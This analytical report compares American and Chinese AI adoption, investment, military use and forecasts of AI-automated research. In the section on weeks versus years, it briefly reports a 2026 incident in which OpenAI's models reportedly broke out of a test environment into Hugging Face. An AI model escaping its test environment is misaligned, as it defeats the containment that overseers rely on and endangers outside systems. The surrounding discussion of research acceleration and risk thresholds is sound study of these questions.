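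Heavy use of AI in China has not reliably brought companies the returns they hoped for. In a September 2026 survey of 205 executives, almost half of the companies were disappointed with their returns and many could not calculate them, according to Yicai Global's *Half of Chinese Firms’ Actual Returns on Using AI Are Below Expectations*. Disappointing returns can still be positive, so this does not show that Chinese firms gain less than the Western firms in the central-bank survey. Both surveys are consistent with AI being at an early stage of a path like that of electrification, which took decades to raise productivity.

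### RAND's dataset of 1,181 firms

In August 2026 a report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, drew attention because it seemed to show that China was ahead in putting AI into the physical world. The report, *AI Development in the United States and China*, covers 1,181 American and Chinese firms and is based on a dataset of companies that develop AI, which RAND compiled from public records. Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, a post in the newsletter China Tech Bite, called it a survey, but RAND did not question the firms. The report shows what AI firms build and for which industries, not how many companies use their products.

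The RAND team collected 26,629 candidates from career profiles, scientific papers, patents and lists of AI companies. They kept 743 American and 438 Chinese for-profit firms that trained or built their own AI systems. Language models did most of the sorting. According to 虎嗅网's *美国兰德智库扒完1181家中美AI公司，发现真正的中美AI差异* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the report, the team dropped a firm if the model's reason for including it contained a word such as "possibly" or "probably". Other models then searched the web to fill in each firm's products, industry and technical methods.

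The two countries' firms look similar in technology but differ in the industries they serve. About 19% in each country develop foundation models, the large general models on which others build products, and similar shares use each of the main model designs. The last two columns show the percentages multiplied by the total number of firms in each country's sample.

| Industry | US firms | Chinese firms | US number | Chinese number |
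|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 15% | 30% | 111 | 131 |
| Transport | 15% | 26% | 111 | 114 |
| Energy | 6% | 12% | 45 | 53 |
| Health care and life sciences | 28% | 17% | 208 | 74 |
| Scientific research | 10% | 5% | 74 | 22 |
| Cybersecurity | 7% | 3% | 52 | 13 |

RAND found similar numbers of manufacturers in China and the United States. Manufacturers make up about twice as large a share of the Chinese firms, but RAND found many more American firms overall. China's clearest lead is in humanoid robots, which are made by 12% of Chinese firms (about 53) and 2% of American firms (about 15). 61% of American firms sell only software, compared with 26% of Chinese firms.

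Chinese AI developers are also more likely than those in the United States to belong to a larger group (57% against 29%) and to build AI mainly for their own company's use (16% against 10%). An AI team inside a car maker or power company does not have to persuade an outside customer to buy. This could speed up adoption in Chinese industry, though RAND did not measure whether it does.

The dataset has serious gaps. RAND relied mainly on English-language sources, and Chinese state-owned companies, banks and utilities publish little about their AI work, so its Chinese counts are minimums. It could not determine the model design for 56% of American and 68% of Chinese firms. It checked the language models' work by hand for only 25 firms and kept the variables on which people and models agreed over 90% of the time. Even 23 matches out of 25 are compatible with a true agreement rate between about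 75% and 98%.

### China's AI Plus plan

China's cabinet, the State Council, set targets for AI adoption in its AI Plus plan of August 2025, which covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The council wants AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. It expects China to have an "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society" by 2035.

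The State Council did not define the penetration rate, which could refer to people, companies or devices. If the rate means the share of professionals who use AI weekly, Xinhua's figures would put China past the 70% target already, but the official count of 602 million users at the end of 2025 was about 43% of the population. Local officials also have an incentive to report success against a national target. Output per worker in the industries that adopt AI would be a better measure of progress, but the surveys don't yet include it for China.

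*Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) places AI Plus within China's races in efficiency, adoption and physical products. These goals support each other. DeepSeek developed a cheaper way for models to process long texts, and Z.ai adopted it. Lower costs make AI affordable in more products, and companies that already make cars, phones or batteries can add it to them.

In the physical race, Chan reports that Unitree made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, that car makers such as Xiaomi and NIO are testing such robots on assembly lines, and that local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots to collect training data. These are production figures and trials, and the robots sold may still do little useful work. Ordinary factory robots are better established, and CSIS estimates that China had about 2 million in operation in 2024, about five times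 as many as the 394,000 in the United States. Most of them repeat programmed movements and use little AI, but the factories that own them have engineers and suppliers who can install smarter machines.

In the physical race, Chan considers Waymo and Tesla the leaders in autonomous driving and rates the best American robot-control models highly. But he doubts that American firms can scale up production as easily as Chinese ones.

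### Distribution abroad

Many countries will use AI that other countries develop. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, a RAND study by Wang and Siler-Evans (2026), tracked visits from 135 countries to the websites of American and Chinese language models between April 2024 and May 2025. The Chinese share rose from about 3% to 13%. Wang and Siler-Evans found that Chinese models had largely caught up in the number of languages they support, and that most people never notice price differences because nearly every chatbot has a free version. They doubt that China's AI diplomacy affects ordinary users, though it engages more governments than American diplomacy does.

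Chinese models have a much larger share of use among software developers. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to about 300 models through one account, publishes how many tokens each model processes. In late 2024, American models processed 85% to 90% of the tokens that went to its seven most popular models, and Chinese models processed almost none. By April 2026, the two countries' models had about equal shares.

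OpenRouter's figures overstate how widely people use Chinese models. They leave out chatbots, requests that customers send directly to a developer such as OpenAI, and models that companies run on their own computers. According to RAND's August report, the service also attracts technically skilled, cost-conscious developers and suits open-weight models. In the first half of 2025, Chinese models had a share of about 25% on OpenRouter, roughly twice their share of website visits that May.

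Token counts also don't measure spending. Chinese models cost about a quarter to a fifth as much as American ones of similar measured ability. If each country's models processed half the tokens, Chinese models would receive 20% of the spending at a quarter of the price and 17% at a fifth. When a company other than the developer hosts an open-weight model, some of that money goes to the host.

Downloads are an even weaker guide to use. According to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, Alibaba's Qwen models had over 100,000 derivatives, or adapted versions, on Hugging Face by March 2026, so developers are clearly building on Qwen. But a company can download a model many times for automatic tests, or download it once and serve millions of customers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report in November that Chinese open-weight models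 were already in wide use across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track.

The United States has its own plan for distribution, the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by order in July 2025. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications for foreign customers, and federal agencies help with financing and diplomacy. These packages may appeal to governments and large companies, which care about long-term support, but they offer less to a small company that wants a free model to adapt. Washington's November rule on remote access also works against the program by making it harder to ship advanced chips to several Southeast Asian countries.

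The United States may be able to lead in selling AI without leading in every layer of the technology. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a Rhodium Group report by Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), compared China with a group of rich democracies it called the G7+. It rated the two sides level in AI models, the G7+ dominant in cloud infrastructure and digital applications, and China dominant in connected devices. A foreign company that uses a free Chinese model may therefore still pay an American company for the cloud service it runs on.

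### Whether use pays for the next lead

A lead in deployment can help at the chip stage if companies spend the revenue from customers on more compute. American companies spend far more than Chinese ones. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, by Chan's account, while Alibaba planned to invest slightly more than $53 billion over three years.

| | Spending per year | Ratio to Alibaba |
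|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (average over three years) | about $18 billion | 1 |
| Average of the four American companies | about $163 billion | 9 |
| The four American companies together | $650 billion | 37 |

The 37-to-1 ratio exaggerates the national gap, because ByteDance, Tencent and other Chinese companies also invest. Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1, according to Stanford's AI Index (reported in The Next Web, 2026). These figures miss much of the Chinese state's funding, such as a new $138 billion national venture capital fund whose main targets include AI in robots and other machines.

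These sums explain much of the growing American lead in compute, but they are weak evidence that AI use pays for it. The four American companies already made large profits from advertising, online shopping, software and cloud services before ChatGPT appeared, and they can borrow. Much of their spending is a bet on future demand for AI, as is investment in OpenAI or Anthropic. If demand disappoints, spending could fall sharply, and CSIS warns that American growth has come to depend on such expectations.

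Model use also funds new compute only if users pay more than their requests cost to answer and the money reaches a company that trains models. Chan says American developers earn far more directly from model use than their Chinese competitors, for whom even a large share of the world's tokens may pay for little new compute. The House Homeland Security Committee believes Chinese companies have now begun to make money from the users they attracted with free models. If so, their disadvantage may shrink.

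High AI use in a country does not by itself help it build better models. People in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore use AI more than Americans do, but much of what they pay goes to foreign suppliers. Revenue from customers worldwide matters more for funding the next round of compute than the share of a country's people who use AI.

China may gain from AI use even without revenue. Luong argues that wide adoption of open models leads to improvements, which attract more users. Outsiders have made thousands of Qwen derivatives, but Alibaba gains from them only if it can use that work in its next model. Robots and cars can collect data from the physical world that no competitor can download, and this data may help more if future AI depends on it.

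Demand for AI also helps Chinese chipmakers. Chan reports that Chinese chips made up nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held 90% or more before 2023. Export controls caused much of that shift, but growing use of AI also adds to Huawei's orders. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Fortune (2026) that the controls had also improved coordination between chip design, manufacturing and adoption in China. Shortages of memory and lithography machines still limit how many orders Huawei can fill.

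## Military case histories and current programmes

Armed forces gain little from a new technology until they change how they fight with it. They get much less feedback than companies, because a company sees its sales every month while a navy may go decades without a major battle. Historians have documented a few weapons well enough to show how their inventors fared against later adopters, and the war in Ukraine now provides evidence about AI.

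### Cost, organisational change and the aircraft carrier

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that who adopts a military innovation depends largely on what it costs and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. By an innovation he means a new way of fighting, such as launching massed aircraft from ships, and not just new equipment. Costs are lower when civilian industry already makes something similar. Reorganising is hardest when the innovation changes what a force sees as its main task or threatens its leading officers, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

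| Cost | Organisational change | Who gains | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Rich states | Nuclear weapons |
| High | High | The few states that manage both, for a long time | Carrier warfare |
| Low | High | Young or flexible groups | Suicide bombing |
| Low | Low | Nobody for long, because the innovation spreads quickly | |

*The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly of Horowitz's book of the same name, explains the suicide-bombing case. Al-Qaeda adopted the tactic, while older groups such as the Provisional IRA, which had succeeded with other methods, did not. An organisation's flexibility is hard to measure. Horowitz used the age of terrorist groups, but critics in H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum on international security, argue that size is a better guide. If analysts choose the measure after they know who adopted the innovation, the theory can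 explain any outcome.

The aircraft carrier is the clearest case of an inventor losing its lead. The British navy completed HMS *Argus*, the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, in 1918. According to Invention & Technology's *How They Got Planes On Ship*, Britain developed this kind of ship in five years, mainly to fight Zeppelin airships, and Admiral Beatty planned to use it to attack the German fleet in harbour. The war ended while *Argus* was still on sea trials, and without Zeppelins to fight, carriers had no clear purpose.

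The Royal Navy was the world's best at using battleships, and it saw carrier aircraft mainly as spotters for them. The American and Japanese navies turned the carrier into a mobile airfield, as Horowitz (2018) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* says all three navies had similar technology and attributes Britain's decline to its command structure and doctrine. From 1918 until the late 1930s, the Royal Air Force controlled the navy's aircraft, so few senior naval officers knew much about flying. The US Navy created its own aviation bureau in 1921 and tested carriers in large annual exercises. A 1926 law reserved command of American carriers for officers with aviation training.

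Britain returned to Beatty's idea in November 1940, when 21 biplanes from one carrier put three Italian battleships out of action in harbour at Taranto. But Japan had the strongest carrier force by the time it attacked Pearl Harbor a year later. It lost four carriers at the Battle of Midway in 1942 and could not replace them quickly enough, while American shipyards completed more than a dozen large carriers during the war. Organisation had helped Japan overtake Britain, and industrial capacity then helped the United States overtake Japan. Since 1945 most countries have bought submarines and missiles to threaten carriers instead of trying to match the American fleet.

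### Dreadnought as a possible reset

The British battleship HMS *Dreadnought*, completed in 1906, carried ten 12-inch guns, compared with four on most earlier battleships, and could reach 21 knots. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) puts its firepower at two to three times that of an older battleship. *Dreadnought* made every existing battleship obsolete, including Britain's own. The table compares the two navies before and after *Dreadnought*, counting ships built or under construction. The last three rows include battlecruisers, which were faster but had thinner armour.

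| Date | Type of ship | Britain | Germany | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Older battleships | about 50 | 24 | 2.1 |
| End of 1907 | New type | 9 | 4 | 2.3 |
| End of 1908 | New type | 10 | 9 | 1.1 |
| August 1914 | New type | 45 | 26 | 1.7 |

The figures for 1907 and 1908 come from Sondhaus, in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*. The 1914 figures come from *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), an article in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online.

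If the new ship alone had caused the fall from 2.1 to 1.1, β in the pass-through formula would be about 0.14, close to a full reset. But Britain still led by more than 2 to 1 at the end of 1907, because it had a head start of about a year on the new design. The gap closed in 1908, when Britain planned only two new capital ships and Germany raised its rate to four a year. Many members of Britain's governing Liberal party wanted to spend the money on social programmes.

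Britain could afford to recover. Its naval budget for 1908–09 was about £35 million, roughly twice Germany's £17 million. After public alarm in 1909, the government ordered eight capital ships in a single year and raised taxes to help pay for them. *Rise of the Dreadnought Battleship, 1906 to 1914* lists 14 British and 11 German ships of the new type completed by the end of 1911, and another 11 British and 5 German ships completed in 1912. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German programme, believed that a fleet two-thirds the size of its opponent's had an even chance of winning. In August 1914 the German total was 58% of the British one.

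*Dreadnought* wiped out most of the value of Britain's old ships, but not of its shipyards and tax revenue. Horowitz stresses Germany's gains, since a newer naval power had fewer old ships to abandon. The encyclopedia article emphasises the final result and concludes that Britain had won the race almost as soon as it began. Both can be right, because Germany gained ground but never came close to parity in completed ships.

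Britain could not have protected its old fleet for long by holding back the Dreadnought design. The United States and Japan were planning similar ships, and according to Gilli and Gilli, the German navy had known of the all-big-gun idea since 1903. AI developers are in much the same position. A new model makes the developer's own earlier models obsolete along with those of its rivals, while the developer's chips, engineers and revenue keep their value.

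### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States first tested and used atomic bombs in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. In Horowitz's theory, nuclear weapons are expensive but require little reorganisation, since an air force can deliver them with bombers and crews much like those it already has. A country can spread the cost over many years, because even a late and crude bomb is powerful, unlike an outdated battleship.

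Soviet spies obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device closely copied it. The Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce the plutonium, so historians usually estimate that spying saved it a year or two.

The American nuclear monopoly gave the United States less influence than might be expected. American forces had a few dozen bombs at most in 1947, and in 1948 the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin even though it had none. By 1950 the United States had about 300 weapons and the Soviet Union about five. That 60 to 1 ratio exaggerates the American advantage, because a handful of bombs could destroy several cities. The claim that a short AI lead would bring a decisive military advantage needs a reason why that lead would achieve more than the nuclear monopoly did.

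Most countries that could have built the atomic bomb chose an alliance with the United States instead, which cost them less. The bomb widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else, but the Soviet Union had its own within four years of the first American one.

### Electricity and general-purpose technologies

Horowitz compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which made many other technologies possible, whereas carriers, battleships and bombs are weapons. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) examine how electricity changed armed forces. They argue that general-purpose technologies make many modest military improvements possible, that the largest effects take decades, and that much of the benefit comes indirectly, through more productive factories. Britain had 154 military aircraft when the First World War began and was building 30,000 a year by the end, partly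 because cheap electricity made mass production easier.

The table gives their dates for two military uses of electricity, with one service that adopted each use early and one that adopted it late.

| Use | Service | Introduced | First used in war | Widely adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | Navy | 1900 (Britain) | 1904–05 | 1914 (Britain) |
| Radio | Air force | 1916–18 | 1916–18, with poor results | 1938 (Germany) |
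| Electric gun firing | Navy | early 1870s (Britain) | 1914–18 | 1914 (half the British battle fleet) |
| Electric gun firing | Army | 1950s (United States) | 1960s | 1960s (United States) |

The time between introduction and wide adoption ranges from about ten to forty years, so the pattern is less uniform than the theory suggests. The last row, on electrically driven machine guns, is also weak evidence of slow diffusion, because the army adopted them soon after General Electric developed them. The long delay before that may mean only that nobody had needed such a gun.

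The reasons for delay are more convincing. The US Navy could have used radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to make it routine, because captains feared that officials on land would give them orders at sea. People also guessed wrong about which uses would matter. Popular writers around 1900 expected electric death rays, while the naval inventor Bradley Fiske, usually a good judge of electrical equipment, wrote in 1904 that radio had no military use.

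Ding and Dafoe also argue that armed forces depend on the civilian economy to make full use of such a technology. Russia was an early innovator in electric sea mines and jammed Japanese radio in 1904, but it had few electrical engineers and bought important components abroad. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, German forces could read detailed Russian orders because the Russian army lacked the equipment and knowledge to encrypt its radio messages. The Germans captured about 100,000 Russian soldiers.

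Russia was poorer than Britain, which could explain the result without any special role for electricity. To test this, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, a narrower technology, and found a much smaller gap between Russia and Britain. The comparison helps, but it covers only two countries and two technologies. The submarine case also doesn't cleanly separate the explanations, because Russian submarines depended on German engines.

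In 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, Ding and Dafoe estimated that AI's military effects could take until about the 2050s to develop fully if AI follows electricity's timetable. They counted from the advances in machine learning of the early 2010s. Horowitz considers the possibility that armed forces will use algorithms much like civilian ones and that AI will spread quickly to many countries. Ding and Dafoe reply that buying one dynamo did not electrify an army. The speed of the transition depends on how much of AI's military value comes from the model itself and how much from changes to communications, training and command.

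### Why weapons have become harder to copy

Germany took three to five years to match the battleship *Dreadnought*. Gilli and Gilli argue that no country could copy an advanced weapon so quickly today. They compare *Dreadnought* with the F-22, an American stealth fighter that entered service in 2005. China began work on its own stealth fighter in the late 1990s. It had access to foreign technology and used cyber-espionage widely, but twenty years later its aircraft was still inferior to the F-22.

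Complexity is their main explanation. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on about 1,000 lines of code, the F-22 on 1.7 million and the F-35 on 5.6 million. Adding components creates many more ways for them to interfere with each other. Tolerances are also very tight. On the F-117, an earlier stealth aircraft, three screws that stuck out by less than an eighth of an inch could make the plane visible to radar.

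In 1906, factories could use the same machine tools and skills for many products. Krupp, the German steelmaker, used its civilian knowledge of steel to produce six-inch armour about as strong as British eight-inch armour. Makers of stealth aircraft and submarine propellers, by contrast, need tools and skills that no civilian company has. Much of the knowledge is also held by teams and isn't in any blueprint. The United States spent ten years and more than $90 million struggling to remake Fogbank, a material in its nuclear warheads, because most of the people who had made it in the 1980s had left and the records were poor.

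Gilli and Gilli chose a case where copying should have been easy, which makes their result more persuasive. But one aircraft is a narrow test of military strength, and China has since built J-20 stealth fighters in large numbers. In late 2024 it also flew prototypes of two newer types. A country may not need equally good aircraft if it has enough slightly worse ones close to where the fighting would be.

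Their argument applies much less to AI models, because rivals can steal or distil them, whereas nobody can learn to build a jet engine by watching it fly. In a weapon that uses AI, the model may be easy to copy, but the sensors, the airframe and the software that connects them are not.

### American and Chinese programmes

American policy in 2026 aims to shorten both kinds of delay. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for the latest models to reach its users within 30 days of public release. Its record on drones is mixed. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced the Replicator programme and promised thousands of autonomous systems within two years, but only hundreds had arrived by the deadline, according to press reports.

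The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts. DefenseScoop (December 2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to start work. The command could help drones as the aviation bureau helped carriers, by giving the officers who specialise in them a budget and a career. It is not yet clear whether the services will give up money or authority to it.

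Anthropic states in its May 2026 paper that the Chinese armed forces already buy commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to support cyberattacks. Purchase records are good evidence of what an armed force wants, but much weaker evidence that the equipment works or that soldiers have learned to use it.

*Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a report by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 343 Chinese military contracts for AI equipment from 2020. Most of the suppliers were private companies founded after 2010. China's military was probably spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, and the true figure could be higher because public records omit classified contracts.

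*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and finds that Chinese military writers are concerned about military data, sensors, communications networks and the testing of AI systems. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little recent combat data of its own. These writers may exaggerate the problems to win funding, but they have little reason to invent them. Together, the two studies suggest that access to commercial AI is not China's main difficulty.

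### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

Ukraine has moved faster than either of the large powers. Alina Polyakova, who heads the Center for European Policy Analysis, writes that AI guidance has raised the share of successful drone strikes from as low as 20% to as high as 80%. Russian jammers try to cut the radio link between pilot and drone, often in the last few hundred metres. Once the pilot has selected a target, an AI-guided drone can finish the attack without the link.

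If the figures are right, raising the hit rate from 20% to 80% cuts the average number of drones a unit needs per hit from five to 1.25, and the number it needs for a 90% chance of at least one hit from eleven to two.

Polyakova gives no source or method for the figures. They closely match estimates that Kateryna Bondar published at CSIS in 2025, which relied largely on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers, officials and manufacturers rather than a controlled trial. Polyakova also compares the worst result without AI ("as low as") to the best result with it ("as high as"). If the usual improvement were from 40% to 60%, a unit would save a third of its drones instead of three-quarters.

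Other differences could inflate the result. The best units may have received AI-guided drones first, and crews may save them for targets that are easy to see. It is also unclear whether the percentages include drones that crashed or lost their signal before the pilot could select a target. A fair test would give both kinds of drone to the same units for similar targets on the same days. Jamming is a good reason to expect a real gain, but the size of that gain is uncertain.

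The speed of adoption is uncertain too. Drones with this guidance still made up a small share of the drones Ukraine bought in 2024, two years into the full-scale war. Even under heavy pressure, moving from a working device to routine use took much longer than weeks.

### Weeks or years

Anthropic's paper makes the much stronger claim that whoever controls a model with a new ability in targeting, vulnerability discovery or swarm coordination can field it in "weeks, not years". The claim supports the company's case for urgent action on chips and distillation. It groups abilities that need only software with ones that need weapons, and the two have very different track records.

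| Case | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in the Firefox browser with Claude Mythos Preview | Release to partners, April 2026 | More fixes in that month than in all of 2025 | under a month |
| Claude 3 and 3.5 for American defence and intelligence agencies | Public release, March and June 2024 | Access on classified systems, November 2024 | about five to eight months |
| Project Maven, image recognition for drone video | Start, April 2017 | First use in the field, December 2017 | eight months |
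| German answer to *Dreadnought* | British ship completed, 1906 | First German ships completed, 1909 | three years |
| China's J-20 stealth fighter | Start of work, late 1990s | Entry into service, 2017 | about twenty years |

The Firefox case supports Anthropic's position, though the example is Anthropic's own and concerns defence. Engineers had the code and the authority to change it, so they could use the model almost immediately. An attacker also needs access to the target's network, an unpatched flaw and, in most armed forces, permission. A new model can shorten the search for flaws to days while the rest of an operation still takes months.

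Needing a company's permission can hold back defenders too. Polyakova describes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face. The clean-up required a capable model with relaxed safety limits, and the one that worked was GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. Defenders could use it without waiting for an American company to relax its restrictions.

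Maven and the first classified versions of Claude took months because technicians had to connect the software to secure networks and officials had to approve it. Once those connections are in place, later versions can follow much faster, and the Pentagon's 30-day target depends on this. Anthropic's figure of "weeks" is therefore plausible for updating a model inside a system that already works, such as an intelligence tool or a planning program.

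They are not plausible for weapons that someone still has to design or build. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, reported in 2025 that major American weapons programmes take almost 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version. Small drones are much faster to make, and Ukrainian manufacturers can change their software between batches. But a model that can coordinate a thousand drones is of little use to an army that has only a hundred, or whose radios cannot connect them.

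The time it takes to field a model can cancel a lead in building one. Suppose an American model is seven months ahead of its Chinese counterpart. If both countries need one month to field their models in cyber operations, the United States keeps its seven-month lead. If the United States needs eight months to approve a model for targeting and China needs two, the lead shrinks to one month. For a new aircraft or ship, a seven-month gap between models hardly matters, because developers will replace both models many times before the weapon is ready. It matters more whether the designers made the software easy to replace.

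## Forecasts that AI-run research will widen small leads

AI models already write code and run experiments that go into the next model, whereas steam engines and electric motors did little to help develop their successors. If AI models take over most of this work, the laboratory with the best model will also have the best researchers and should improve fastest. In memory chips, battleships and earlier AI models, followers had time to copy or improve on what the leader had done. If AI runs the research, followers might never get that time, and a lead of a few months could become permanent.

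### A constant lag can hide a growing lead

Suppose a follower always stays seven months behind. The size of the leader's advantage then depends on how quickly capability doubles.

| Doubling time | Lead ratio with a seven-month lag | Lag that would keep the ratio at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.5 | 7 months |
| 4 months | 3.4 | 2.3 months |
| 1 month | 128 | 18 days |

AI-run research could therefore widen the leader's advantage in capability without lengthening the follower's lag. If each laboratory's speed depends only on how good its own models are, the follower accelerates in the same way seven months after the leader. The lag grows only if the leader has some further advantage, such as more compute.

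The lag also changes slowly when only the leader speeds up. If effective compute grows tenfold a year for both sides, and a leader seven months ahead then speeds up to a hundredfold a year, the follower spends the next seven months reaching levels that the leader passed before speeding up. The lag therefore stays at seven months while the lead ratio rises from 3.8 to about 15. After a year the lag is only nine and a half months, and the ratio is 38.

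If both sides double their pace and the lag stays at seven months, the ratio of effective compute is also about 15. With a tenfold lead in chips, that would raise β, the strength of pass-through, from 0.58 to 1.17, so the lead would grow between chips and models instead of shrinking. But these ratios measure inputs. A model with 38 times the effective compute is not 38 times as useful, and nobody knows how much better it would be at a given job.

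### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, whose answers are easy to check.

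Bot Mutiny's news summary *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the numbers, which are based mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on its index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
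| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Many of the benchmarks are also close to their maximum scores, which makes recent progress harder to measure.

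The result depends on models that the public cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace, but the unreleased models rule out that reading.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. AI still cannot make major contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers told METR that they had seen "signs of life".

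Readers cannot check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other developers. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the METR team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

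Anthropic had been more cautious in public. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company said in its August risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

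METR compared Anthropic with its own past, which cannot show whether Anthropic is advancing faster than its rivals. Other laboratories also use AI in their research and may have sped up as much.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling what researchers get done. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

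Models improve through bigger training runs and better algorithms. If the two normally contribute equally and training runs keep growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

Better algorithms in turn need both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute does not speed up, progress on algorithms rises with the square root of the work. Doubling progress then takes four times the work, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra adds that fast progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, and puts the necessary speed-up today at about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelvefold.

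The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a survey from May 2026 (METR, 2026), people estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's own staff, who knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated the benefit, gave the lowest answers of any group.

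Counts of code also exaggerate how much more researchers get done. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. In July, METR (2026) published formulas for converting this into a gain in researchers' total output, which also depends on choosing experiments and interpreting results. In the simplest version, the gain is 8 raised to the power of coding's share of the work. If coding is a third of the work, researchers get twice as much done, and if it is half, 2.8 times as much. A tenfold gain would require AI to help with nearly all the other work too.

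Arvind Narayanan doubts that such task-level gains lead to much faster progress. In September, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Narayanan notes that the highest level on Anthropic's automation scale was still at 0%. He expects people to remain a bottleneck because they will keep the work that is hard to specify as a task. He adds that many software teams already let AI write nearly all their code but release software only moderately faster. METR's doubling is evidence against the strongest form of this view, at least inside one laboratory, but it covers the kind of task on which Narayanan would expect AI to do best.

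### The AI Futures Project's dates

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, published a new forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The group estimates that AI alone has sped up progress 1.7-fold. Crediting AI with 80% of a 1.9-fold speed-up gives about the same number (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Even the most aggressive version of a model the group had published less than three months earlier gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

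Forecasters used several methods to estimate when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. That would be roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |
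| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up for each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, assuming that better software alone can keep progress accelerating | during 2027 |
| Their own model, keeping only the runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

All of them now think this researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at almost every task before 2028.

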